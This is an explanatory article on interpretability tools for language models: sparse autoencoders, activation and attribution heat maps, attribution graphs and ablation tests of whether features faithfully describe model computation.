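# Heat maps of a model's internal features, and steering as a test of whether they are faithful

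## What the heat map and the causal test are

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, computes with long lists of numbers whose meaning people can't read directly. Interpretability researchers therefore break the lists into features, each of which should stand for one concept, such as a city, a bug in a program, or a wish to be alone. A heat map shows these features for one text. It typically has a row for each feature and a column for each piece of the text, with stronger colour where a feature is more active. In the causal test, which comes after the map, researchers turn a feature up or down while the model runs and compare the new output with the original. If a feature is labelled "sadness", turning it up should make the reply sadder.

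### How text becomes a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its basic task is to predict the next token. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward part, a large set of simple units ("neurons") that processes each token's vector separately.

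Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, rather than overwriting the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

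After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication turns the vector at the final token into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. A logit is the score of a possible next token before the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can steer the model by adding another vector at a middle layer, then measure how the logits change.

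### Why directions and not single neurons

Some single neurons correspond to an obvious concept, but many others respond to several unrelated things. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The neurons typically fired in multiple unrelated contexts, and the features were easier to interpret. For 82% of the features the team checked, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the features were not just relabeled neurons. Whether features are a better basis than neurons is still unsettled, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a basis as learned features.

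The residual stream has no neurons at all, only coordinates. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So a single coordinate has no special claim to mean anything. (In practice some coordinates do stand out. An Anthropic study, *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream*, provisionally blames Adam, a widely used training algorithm.)

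A network can also store more features than it has dimensions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it has vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and the network can use these for the extra features. Because the angles are not exact, a reading of one feature picks up traces of others. This interference stays small if only a few features are active at a time. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that, under reasonable sparsity, one layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, in a form that later layers can easily read.

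### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this leans on an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their activity. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) the researcher Chris Olah restated it as two conditions. Concepts combine by addition: when two are present, the vector contains the sum of their two vectors. And intensity is length: more of a concept means a longer vector in the same direction. In symbols,

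$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

where each $d$ is a direction and each $a$ is the strength of that concept at the moment.

Turning a feature up predictably requires that concepts add and that a concept's intensity is the length of its vector. If concepts add, subtracting $a_1 d_1$ removes one concept and leaves the rest unchanged. Doubling $a_1$ gives twice as much of the same concept if intensity is length. If either condition fails, the same operation does something else, and we can't predict the effect from the feature's label.

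It is still an open question how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, on which all features are linear, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version; some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Many cases support the weak version, but each concerns one concept in one model, and a failure elsewhere would not refute it. Whether a feature appears linear also depends heavily on how a researcher defines the concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, simple linear readouts of "black piece or white piece" were right only 62–75% of the time, while readouts of "my piece or your piece" reached 99%.

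The survey raises another problem for steering. Researchers can read a concept off a direction, or add the direction to change the concept. The best-known theory connecting these two uses covers only the model's last layer, but the Claude 3 Sonnet features come from the middle layer.

Olah does not see circular features as much of a problem, arguing that a feature may take up several dimensions as long as addition and scaling still work. Features that encode a quantity may be harder to fit into this view. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) suggests that some directions carry a value such as a coordinate. Lengthening such a vector would make it represent a different place rather than represent the same place more strongly.

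### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the directions in advance. The usual way to find them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much shallower network that researchers train on recordings of the first one's activity. Let $x$ be the residual stream at one token and one layer. The SAE approximates it as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector (the bias), $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature activation, the strength of feature $i$ at this token. The encoder computes the activations:

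$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

It multiplies $x$ by a detector vector $e_i$, adds an offset $c_i$ and sets any negative result to zero. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small on average:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising $\lambda$ makes the SAE use fewer features at once, so the result is easier to read but reconstructs $x$ less accurately. The penalty includes the factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the decoder direction, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions, without changing the reconstruction.

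The loss has no term for human concepts or for the model's predictions. Many features turn out to be readable, but that is an empirical finding, and whether the model uses them is a separate question. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating. A feature fires because of its encoder vector $e_i$, but steering adds a different vector, the decoder's $d_i$, so the texts that activate a feature need not resemble the text that steering produces.

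Templeton and colleagues built three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. These dictionaries are old by now, but they were the first on a model of that size and they give an idea of the numbers involved. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead (they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens), which left some 12 million in use.

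The remainder, $x - \hat{x}$, could thus hold as much as 35% of the variance, and it has no row on any heat map because it has no features. Some of it may be noise, but some is surely concepts that the dictionary lacks. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Rarer concepts are less likely to have features. The team estimates that a dictionary needs around a billion live features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Olah compares the rare features that haven't been extracted to dark matter, and guesses that there are at least a hundred times as many as the SAE found.

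So a concept's absence from a map is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. The concept may be in the remainder that the SAE doesn't capture, or several broader features may express it jointly, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The 65% is also a share of variance, which measures the size of activity rather than its influence, so a small component that the SAE misses could still decide the next token.

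### What "changing a feature's weight" means

Popular accounts often describe steering as changing a feature's "weight". In machine learning the weights are the model's parameters, the numbers that training fixes, and steering leaves every one of them alone. It changes activations during a run. Templeton and colleagues split $x$ into the reconstruction and the remainder, replace the activation of one feature with a value $v$ of their choosing, and add the remainder back unchanged. The layers above then carry on from

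$$x' = x + (v - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

Clamping a feature therefore means adding a multiple of one direction to the residual stream, which they did at every token. The model returns to its original state when the experimenter stops. Setting $v$ to zero removes the feature, but not any part of the concept that lies in the remainder.

### Three claims behind the word "faithful"

Researchers call a feature or a map faithful when it describes what the model uses, and so predicts the effects of intervening on the model. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues conceded that they had no rigorous way to establish this for their features. This is difficult partly because people conflate three claims. The first is that the label correctly describes when the feature is active. The second is that the features at the top of the map caused a particular output. The third is that changing the feature by steering produces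 what the label describes.

Claims about when a feature fires are the easiest to check, because one only has to look at texts. Anthropic distinguishes specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature fires, from sensitivity, which is whether the feature fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly a thousand activations for each of four features with simple meanings, and the strong activations matched the labels well. They add that a feature could respond reliably to something and still have no function in the model.

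Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both look, from their top examples, like features for green. When the prompt asks for the colour of grass in one word, both fire at the same token. Suppressing the first changes the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second changes nothing. A heat map that ranked the second feature high as a cause would therefore be wrong, even if it labelled the feature accurately. When the prompt instead asks for the hex value of green, the code that web designers use, suppressing the second feature changes the answer to the code for blue, so a claim that a feature is a cause applies only to a particular prompt and output.

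More generally, how strongly a feature activates is a poor predictor of its causal effect. On two prompts that Templeton and colleagues studied in full, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of switching it off was only 0.12. Statistical association across many prompts can also mislead. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", after which "Turkish" had a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that their statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after the fact as an illustration, but they also prove that the problem is general.

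The proof uses the fact that ordinary prompts reveal the model's response only at the values of $x$ that those prompts produce. Let $F(x)$ be the output, and let $\zeta$ be a direction at right angles to all the variation among the observed values. Adding $\zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$ to $F$, where $x_1$ is one of those values, gives a new function that agrees with $F$ on every observed prompt. Every correlation is therefore the same for both functions, but a push along $\zeta$ affects them differently. Researchers can't learn what a push does from observation alone, so they have to compute the model's gradients or actually push.

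When researchers do steer with a feature, the effect may not match its label. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in a Gemma 2 model that fires on the word "primary". Moderate steering had no meaningful effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with another feature produced fluent sentences about hair, although none of the tokens that activated it most strongly were among the tokens it promotes. In other cases, the output changes coherently but not in the way the label suggests. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports on features whose top examples were disclaimers by an AI about itself. Steering with them switched the output to a contemplative voice in one model and to a collective "we" in another.

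If steering a feature changes the model's reply, that does not show that the feature influenced the unsteered reply. Templeton and colleagues steered features in contexts where they were inactive, which is how they got Claude 3 Sonnet to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature with zero activation adds nothing to the unsteered reply and would be blank on a heat map of that reply, even if clamping it to a high value has a dramatic effect.

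## Drawing the heat map

A heat map of features can show either how active each feature is (an activation map) or how much each feature contributed to a particular output (an attribution map). The two kinds of map look alike, but they often highlight different features. An activation map needs only the feature activations that the SAE already computes, while an attribution map also needs the model's gradients. The attribution map also changes depending on which output the researcher is studying.

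### Colouring by activation

To draw an activation map, a researcher runs the text through the model once, records the residual stream at the SAE's layer and applies the encoder to it at every token. The activation $f_i(x)$ sets the colour of the cell for feature $i$ at that token. Templeton and colleagues use white for no activation and orange for the strongest. This takes little compute, because one run of the model covers both the prompt and the reply.

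Colours in different rows are comparable only if the activations share a scale, but decoder directions can differ in length. Templeton and colleagues therefore multiplied $f_i(x)$ by the length of $d_i$ and reported the product, which is the length of the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream. For features of computer code, they dropped the shades and gave every nonzero cell the same colour, which made the result look like syntax highlighting.

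Researchers also draw heat maps of one feature across many texts to find out what it responds to. The usual procedure, described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), is to compute the feature's activation over a large collection of text, sort the results into bins by strength, and show a random sample of texts from each bin.

A heat map of a single text can be misleading. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one feature fires on the word "is", with an activation of 3.6, and looks like a feature for "is". On other prompts it also fires on "the" and "as", and it reaches about 63 on a "the" just before "capital city". Birardi and Paulo conclude that it prepares the model to output "capital".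 The colour scale also matters, because a cell at 3.6 looks almost white if the scale runs to the feature's maximum, but may be the brightest in its row if the scale runs only to the maximum in the Dallas prompt.

Strong activation often reflects something obvious about the text. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished text *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*, which the model continues with "sad". Apart from several features that fired strongly on the marker that opens every text, the most active were features for needing or wanting to be alone, for "be" in phrases like "want to be", and for the word "alone", in that order. These features describe the sentence, but they don't show how the model gets from a wish to be alone to a feeling. When the team instead ranked features by their estimated effect on the answer, the top two were the features for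 wanting to be alone and for sadness.

### Colouring by attribution

An attribution map starts from a choice of output. The researcher picks the token to explain, here "sad", and a baseline token to compare it with, here "happy". The quantity to explain is the difference between their logits:

$$m = \ell_{\text{target}} - \ell_{\text{baseline}}$$

The researcher runs the model on the prompt and then takes the gradient of $m$ with respect to the residual stream $x$ at the SAE's layer. The gradient, written $\nabla_x m$, is a vector as long as $x$. Each of its entries gives the rate at which $m$ would change if the corresponding entry of $x$ rose slightly. Its dot product with the decoder direction $d_i$ gives the rate at which $m$ would change if the model had slightly more of feature $i$. Multiplying by the feature's activation gives the attribution:

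$$\text{attr}_i = f_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_x m\big)$$

We multiply because switching the feature off would subtract $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from $x$. If $m$ were linear in $x$, it would fall by exactly $\text{attr}_i$. The layers above are not linear, so the attribution is an estimate. In the two cases Templeton and colleagues worked through in full, it correlated at 0.8 with the effect of actually switching features off. A positive score means that the feature pushed the model towards the target token, and a negative score means that it pushed towards the baseline, so the map needs a colour for each sign.

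An invented example shows how the two kinds of map can disagree. Suppose that feature A and feature B are both active at the same token:

| Feature | Activation | Gradient along its direction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Feature A ranks first on the activation map because it is four times as strong as B. B ranks first on the attribution map, with three times A's score, because the later layers respond twelve times as strongly to a unit of B as to a unit of A. A might be a punctuation feature that is always strong but hardly affects this answer.

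Attribution is popular because it is fast. One forward run and one backward run give the gradient at every token, and the rest is multiplication. Measuring the same effects by ablation takes a separate run for each active feature at each token. With 300 active features per token, a twenty-token prompt would need 6,000 runs. Templeton and colleagues therefore often used attribution as a filter and ablated only the features that scored well.

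The drawback of an attribution map is that it explains only one choice between tokens. A reply of a hundred tokens has a hundred attribution maps for each way of choosing the baseline, whereas a single activation map covers the whole reply. Anyone who wants a heat map of why a model gave a certain reply has to either decide which word of the reply reflects the decision or combine many maps.

### Why the baseline matters

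Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a feature that raises every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. One logit alone is therefore little evidence of the model's choice, and the researcher has to compare it with a baseline. Templeton and colleagues used either the logit of a specific rival token or the average of all the logits.

The baseline determines which features cancel out. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that each unit of feature B raises the target's logit by 0.9 and the baseline's by 0.3. The difference is the 0.6 in the table. If the researcher instead picks a baseline token whose logit rises by 0.8 per unit of B, the gradient along B's direction falls to 0.1 and B's attribution falls to 0.2. If nothing changes for A, A moves to the top of the map, although the model, the prompt and the answer are the same.

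Using a close rival as the baseline helps show why the model output one city rather than another, because features that favour cities in general mostly cancel. If the baseline is the average of all logits, those same features can score highly, since they help explain why the model output a city at all. Both maps may be correct, but they explain different things, so an attribution map is hard to interpret without knowing its baseline.

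### Sacramento against Albany

The best-known example in Templeton and colleagues' work is the prompt *Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is*. Claude 3 Sonnet correctly completed it with "Sacramento", which presumably required connecting the player to a place, the place to a state and the state to its capital. The team used "Albany" as the baseline because it was the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals.

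"Scaling Monosemanticity" computed attributions for the middle layer and also ablated every active feature, one at a time. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles (this feature responds to things like local phone numbers) and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. The same five had the largest attributions, in a slightly different order.

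Someone reading an activation map would probably have missed most of these features. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, the California feature was 97th and the Los Angeles feature was 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effect, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution.

These features might have been active only because they relate to Kobe Bryant in general, so the researchers tried a related prompt that asked for his team's biggest rival. The model's answer began with "Boston", for the Boston Celtics. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as we would expect if the model had used them earlier to find the state.

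Templeton and colleagues warn that the example is "somewhat cherry-picked". With other baseline tokens, both attribution and ablation brought up features less obviously linked to the answer, such as ones for trivia questions or for geographical locations in general. They suspect that these features steer the model towards naming a city rather than giving an odd but grammatical continuation (for instance, that the capital of the state where Bryant played is the capital of the state where Bryant played). For some other prompts, the top features mainly described the input words or the coming output, with no visible intermediate step. The case shows that intermediate steps can appear on an attribution map and be nearly invisible on an activation map, but not how often this happens.

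### From one layer to a graph

The team attributes the uninformative prompts to interesting computation that took place before or after the middle layer, the only one their SAE covered. Even a good one-layer map lists the Lakers and California features side by side without showing whether one led to the other or both came directly from Bryant's name.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with attribution graphs, which connect features across layers. The features come from transcoders rather than SAEs. While an SAE reconstructs the vector it takes in, a transcoder takes in the input of a feed-forward part and learns to predict that part's output, also as a sum of a few features, so it imitates a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later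 one. Graphs can also be built from the model's own neurons, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features in late layers closely match single neurons anyway.

Ameisen and colleagues replace all the feed-forward parts with the transcoder, leave the attention parts unchanged, and call the result a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, their largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens, to which the original gave a probability above 80%. Even so, a replacement model that differs from the original this often can't be relied on to explain a particular answer.

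They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's version. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from one token to another, and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors. On that prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. The outputs would match even with a very bad transcoder, because the error terms make up whatever is missing, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

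What the freezing does is make the influence between features linear, which makes it easy to compute. The graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features (one node for each feature at each token), the error terms, and the candidate outputs. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of one unit of it on the target's input, along all paths that don't pass through another feature. This is the attribution formula again, with a new target. Instead of asking how a feature affects a difference between logits, one asks how it affects the reading that a later feature takes with its encoder vector.

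The weights of all edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a Texas feature receives 3 from a Dallas feature, 1 from a feature for states and 1 from an error node. Its total input is 5, a fifth of which is unexplained because it comes from the error node. The scores in a one-layer attribution map are estimates, because the gradient ignores nonlinearities in the layers above, but the graph's edge weights are exact for the local replacement model. Researchers can only tell how well that model represents the original by intervening on the original.

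A baseline is still necessary at the output end. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the calculation subtracts the average over the whole vocabulary from each output token's vector, which amounts to using the average logit as the baseline. Hanna and colleagues' software also accepts the difference between two chosen tokens.

A graph adds the order in which features affect one another. Ameisen and colleagues asked the 18-layer model to complete the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, and it continued with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features for saying that word's first letter in the right position, and these feed features for saying "DAG". Similarly, when Gemma-2-2B named the capital of the state containing Dallas, Hanna and colleagues found Texas features between Dallas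 and Austin.

The choice of dictionary also affects the picture here. For an analogy whose answer is Copenhagen's country, a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer has a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapses them into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the separate transcoders also show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, which the simpler graph omits. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model works that way, the simpler graph is unfaithful to it.

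### Pruning and error nodes

A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To cut it down, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output through all paths, however long. They take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If $A$ is the table of these rescaled weights, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

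gives the total influence of every node on every other. The term $A$ covers direct connections, $A^2$ covers paths with one node in between, and so on. If Texas supplies half of the input to an output node and an error node supplies a fifth of the input to Texas, that path contributes 0.1.

The algorithm then keeps the smallest set of nodes that accounts for about 80% of the influence on the output, and the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable, and they call them arbitrary. The following figures are for one acronym prompt. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph, leaving out the error nodes.

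| Share of influence to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default graph thus shows 55 nodes, and 30% of the relevant input comes from outside them. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a node that works against the output can rank as high as one that promotes it, and only the sign of its edges distinguishes the two.

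Error nodes in the graph correspond to the remainder that an SAE fails to capture. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody knows what they represent. The graph improves on a one-layer map, which leaves its remainder out, by showing how much of an answer passes through these unexplained nodes. Even with 30 million features, the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later Anthropic model, left an average reconstruction error of 21.7%.

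Sometimes error nodes dominate part of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request to write malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They point out that such text is unlike the transcoder's training data. That is worrying for anyone who wants to use these graphs to study attacks, since attackers often write strange prompts on purpose.

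### What a graph leaves out

Another gap comes from freezing the attention patterns. A graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. For example, Haiku continues the text *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt* with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this limitation made the graphs essentially useless.

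Graphs, like activation maps, show only active features, but a feature can also matter because something suppressed it. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question, one would have to show a feature whose activation is zero. Ameisen and colleagues get around this by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin. They look at features that are active on at least one of the two, which includes features that are inactive on the prompt under study but active on the other.

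Finally, each graph covers a single prompt. In a joint review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors call the graphs "execution traces" because they can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. They use addition as an example of how the dictionary may hide the larger pattern. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Transcoders split this structure into many separate features for particular combinations of digits, which may reproduce the right answers without reflecting the structure itself.

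### Open tools and what they display

Anthropic released its graph-drawing software, a library called circuit-tracer, to the public in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Hanna and colleagues describe a display with four panes. The first shows the whole graph and lets users choose how much to prune. When a user clicks on a node, the second lists the nodes that affect it most and the nodes it affects most. The third describes the selected feature, showing the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it raises and lowers most. In the fourth, users collect important nodes, group similar ones and name the groups.

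The colours in this display are easy to misread because the highlighted texts in the feature pane are activation maps showing where the feature fires in a general collection of text, not in the prompt under study. Only the graph and its list of connections concern that prompt.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, runs circuit-tracer in the browser for a few small models. It also accepts graphs made with other software and offers labels written by a language model. For those who run the library themselves, PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists ready-made transcoders for open models, the largest of which is a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

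Newer displays include some of the attention information that earlier graphs leave out. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, that use an extension by the research group OpenMOSS. Circles stand for transcoder features and triangles for features of the attention parts. Selecting a triangle shows the pairs of features that made the model attend from one token to another, which the Aunt Sally graph doesn't show. For an OpenAI model of Python code, the same site shows the strongest negative activations beside the strongest positive ones, because both carry meaning in that model. One unit activates positively on the keyword "for" and negatively on the function "sorted". An ordinary activation map, which runs from white to orange, would show only the positive activations.

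Drawing a graph takes little compute once a transcoder exists. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports times from a few seconds to a minute or two for Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models.

Training the transcoder takes the most computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, for a cross-layer transcoder on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) offer an open library that covers training as well as drawing. They trained a transcoder with about a million features for a 1-billion-parameter model in 17 hours on eight H100s, and compressed the recorded activity for that run from about 20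 terabytes to about 4. Their display shows much the same things as Neuronpedia's, but they built it to be easier for other researchers to modify.

Someone then has to read the graph. Birardi and Paulo say a typical graph for a short factual prompt to Gemma-2-2B has 600 to 5,000 features, and they cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to work through one prompt. They propose grouping the features automatically, based on how each one responds to a handful of related prompts. On the Dallas prompt, their method sorted 458 features into eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83. The version annotated by hand on Neuronpedia used 21 features in five groups and reached 0.70. The automatic version covers more partly because it includes over twenty times as many features. It is perhaps more surprising that 21 well-chosen features can account for so much of the graph.

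## Checking the map by switching features off

An attribution score predicts how much the difference between two logits would fall without the feature. Researchers test the prediction by ablation, which means removing the feature, running the model again and measuring the new difference. Feature B from the invented example had an attribution of 1.2. Suppose the target's logit exceeds the baseline's by 3.0 in the normal run and by 2.3 without B. The measured effect is 0.7, so B did raise the target's logit relative to the baseline's, but by little more than half the predicted amount.

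### Removing one feature

Zero-ablation sets the feature's activation to zero and leaves everything else at that layer alone:

$$x_{\text{zero}} = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Mean-ablation instead sets the activation to $\bar f_i$, the feature's average over a collection of prompts:

$$x_{\text{mean}} = x + \big(\bar f_i - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

The choice between zero-ablation and mean-ablation can change the result. Suppose a feature for capital cities has an activation of 5 on every prompt in a set about capitals. Zero-ablation removes it, and the model may stop naming cities. Mean-ablation over the same set replaces 5 with 5, so nothing changes. Zero is a natural reference point for SAE features because almost all of them are inactive at almost every token. Mean-ablation is more useful for explaining why the model gave this answer and not the answers it gives to similar prompts, but it also switches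 a feature slightly on at tokens where the feature was off.

Both formulas start from the real residual stream $x$ and not from the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. If a researcher passed on the reconstruction with one feature missing, the total change to the model's activity would be

$$-f_i(x)\, d_i - (x - \hat{x})$$

The second part is the SAE's remainder, or error term. It can be large, so deleting it might disturb the model more than deleting the feature would. If both were deleted, even a feature with no function would seem to matter. Templeton and colleagues therefore left the error term in place when they steered, and Guo and colleagues did so in all their ablations.

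Each removal needs its own run because the later layers combine everything they receive. Removing two features in one run shows only their combined effect, and the same applies to removing one feature at two tokens. Guo and colleagues used fewer runs by removing a feature at all tokens except the first together, which shows whether the feature mattered but not at which tokens.

Such details can change the result. The forum post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways in which ablation experiments vary and retests three published circuits, each a set of components that supposedly performs a task. In these tests, the experimenter does the opposite, removing everything outside the circuit and checking whether the model can still do the task. Under a more precise method, two of the three circuits were much less faithful than reported. An ablation figure therefore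 means little unless the report also states the replacement value, which tokens were affected and how the output was measured.

### How well attribution predicts ablation

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between attribution and ablation. This was encouraging but limited evidence, since it came from one layer of one model and two prompts that the team chose as illustrations.

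Guo and colleagues ran a much larger test on four open models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), each with a published SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks covered capitals in two formats, languages, birthplaces, occupations, antonyms, last letters of words, two kinds of pattern in the prompt, addition and subtraction. They wrote about 8,800 prompts, used four fifths of them to select features with a statistical method, and kept the rest for testing.

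On the test prompts, they zero-ablated the selected features one at a time, covering about 43,500 pairs of prompt and feature. They measured how each ablation changed the log-probability of the correct answer and compared the change with two predictions. The first was the gradient estimate that an attribution map is based on. The second used only correlation. They fitted a straight line across similar prompts, relating how strongly the feature's direction was present at the last token to the log-probability of the answer, and used the slope to predict the effect of removing the feature.

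| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, fitted line | Correlation with real effect, gradient | Correlation with real effect, fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The 17% figure makes the fitted line look worse than a coin toss because the line uses only the last token. It predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a miss. Averaging over all the tokens of the prompt is fairer and removed most of these zero predictions, but the predicted effects were still typically 3 to 18 times as large as the gradient estimates and had the opposite sign in 16–54% of cases. Correlation is therefore still a poor guide, though better than the 17% suggests.

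The gradient estimate predicts the direction of a feature's effect very well, but its accuracy on size is mixed. On the Gemma models, which researchers use for much of this work, the correlation is near 0.6, so an attribution map ranks features only roughly.

On the prompt about the language of Turkey, removing the feature that the statistical method ranked first barely affected the answer "Turkish", although it changed the model's activity four times as much as removing the feature ranked 23rd, which had been suppressing that answer. The gradient estimates were close to the real changes for both features. On the standardized scale that Guo and colleagues use, the estimates were 0.012 for the first-ranked feature and 0.224 for the 23rd, and the real changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

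They also used attribution to select sets of up to ten features and removed each set on new prompts. Removing these sets had larger effects than removing sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. The effects were also larger than for sets from the original statistical method in 23 of the 28, but that advantage was no longer reliable once the team accounted for the small number of tasks.

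### Why watching activations isn't enough

Guo and colleagues prove that better statistics or more prompts can't rescue the correlational approach for any intervention that moves the activity in a direction the recorded prompts don't cover. Similarly, a surveyor who measures the height of the ground only along one road can't tell from those measurements whether the road crosses a plain or runs along a steep hillside. Ablation often moves the activity in a direction that the recorded prompts don't cover, so the recordings don't determine its effect.

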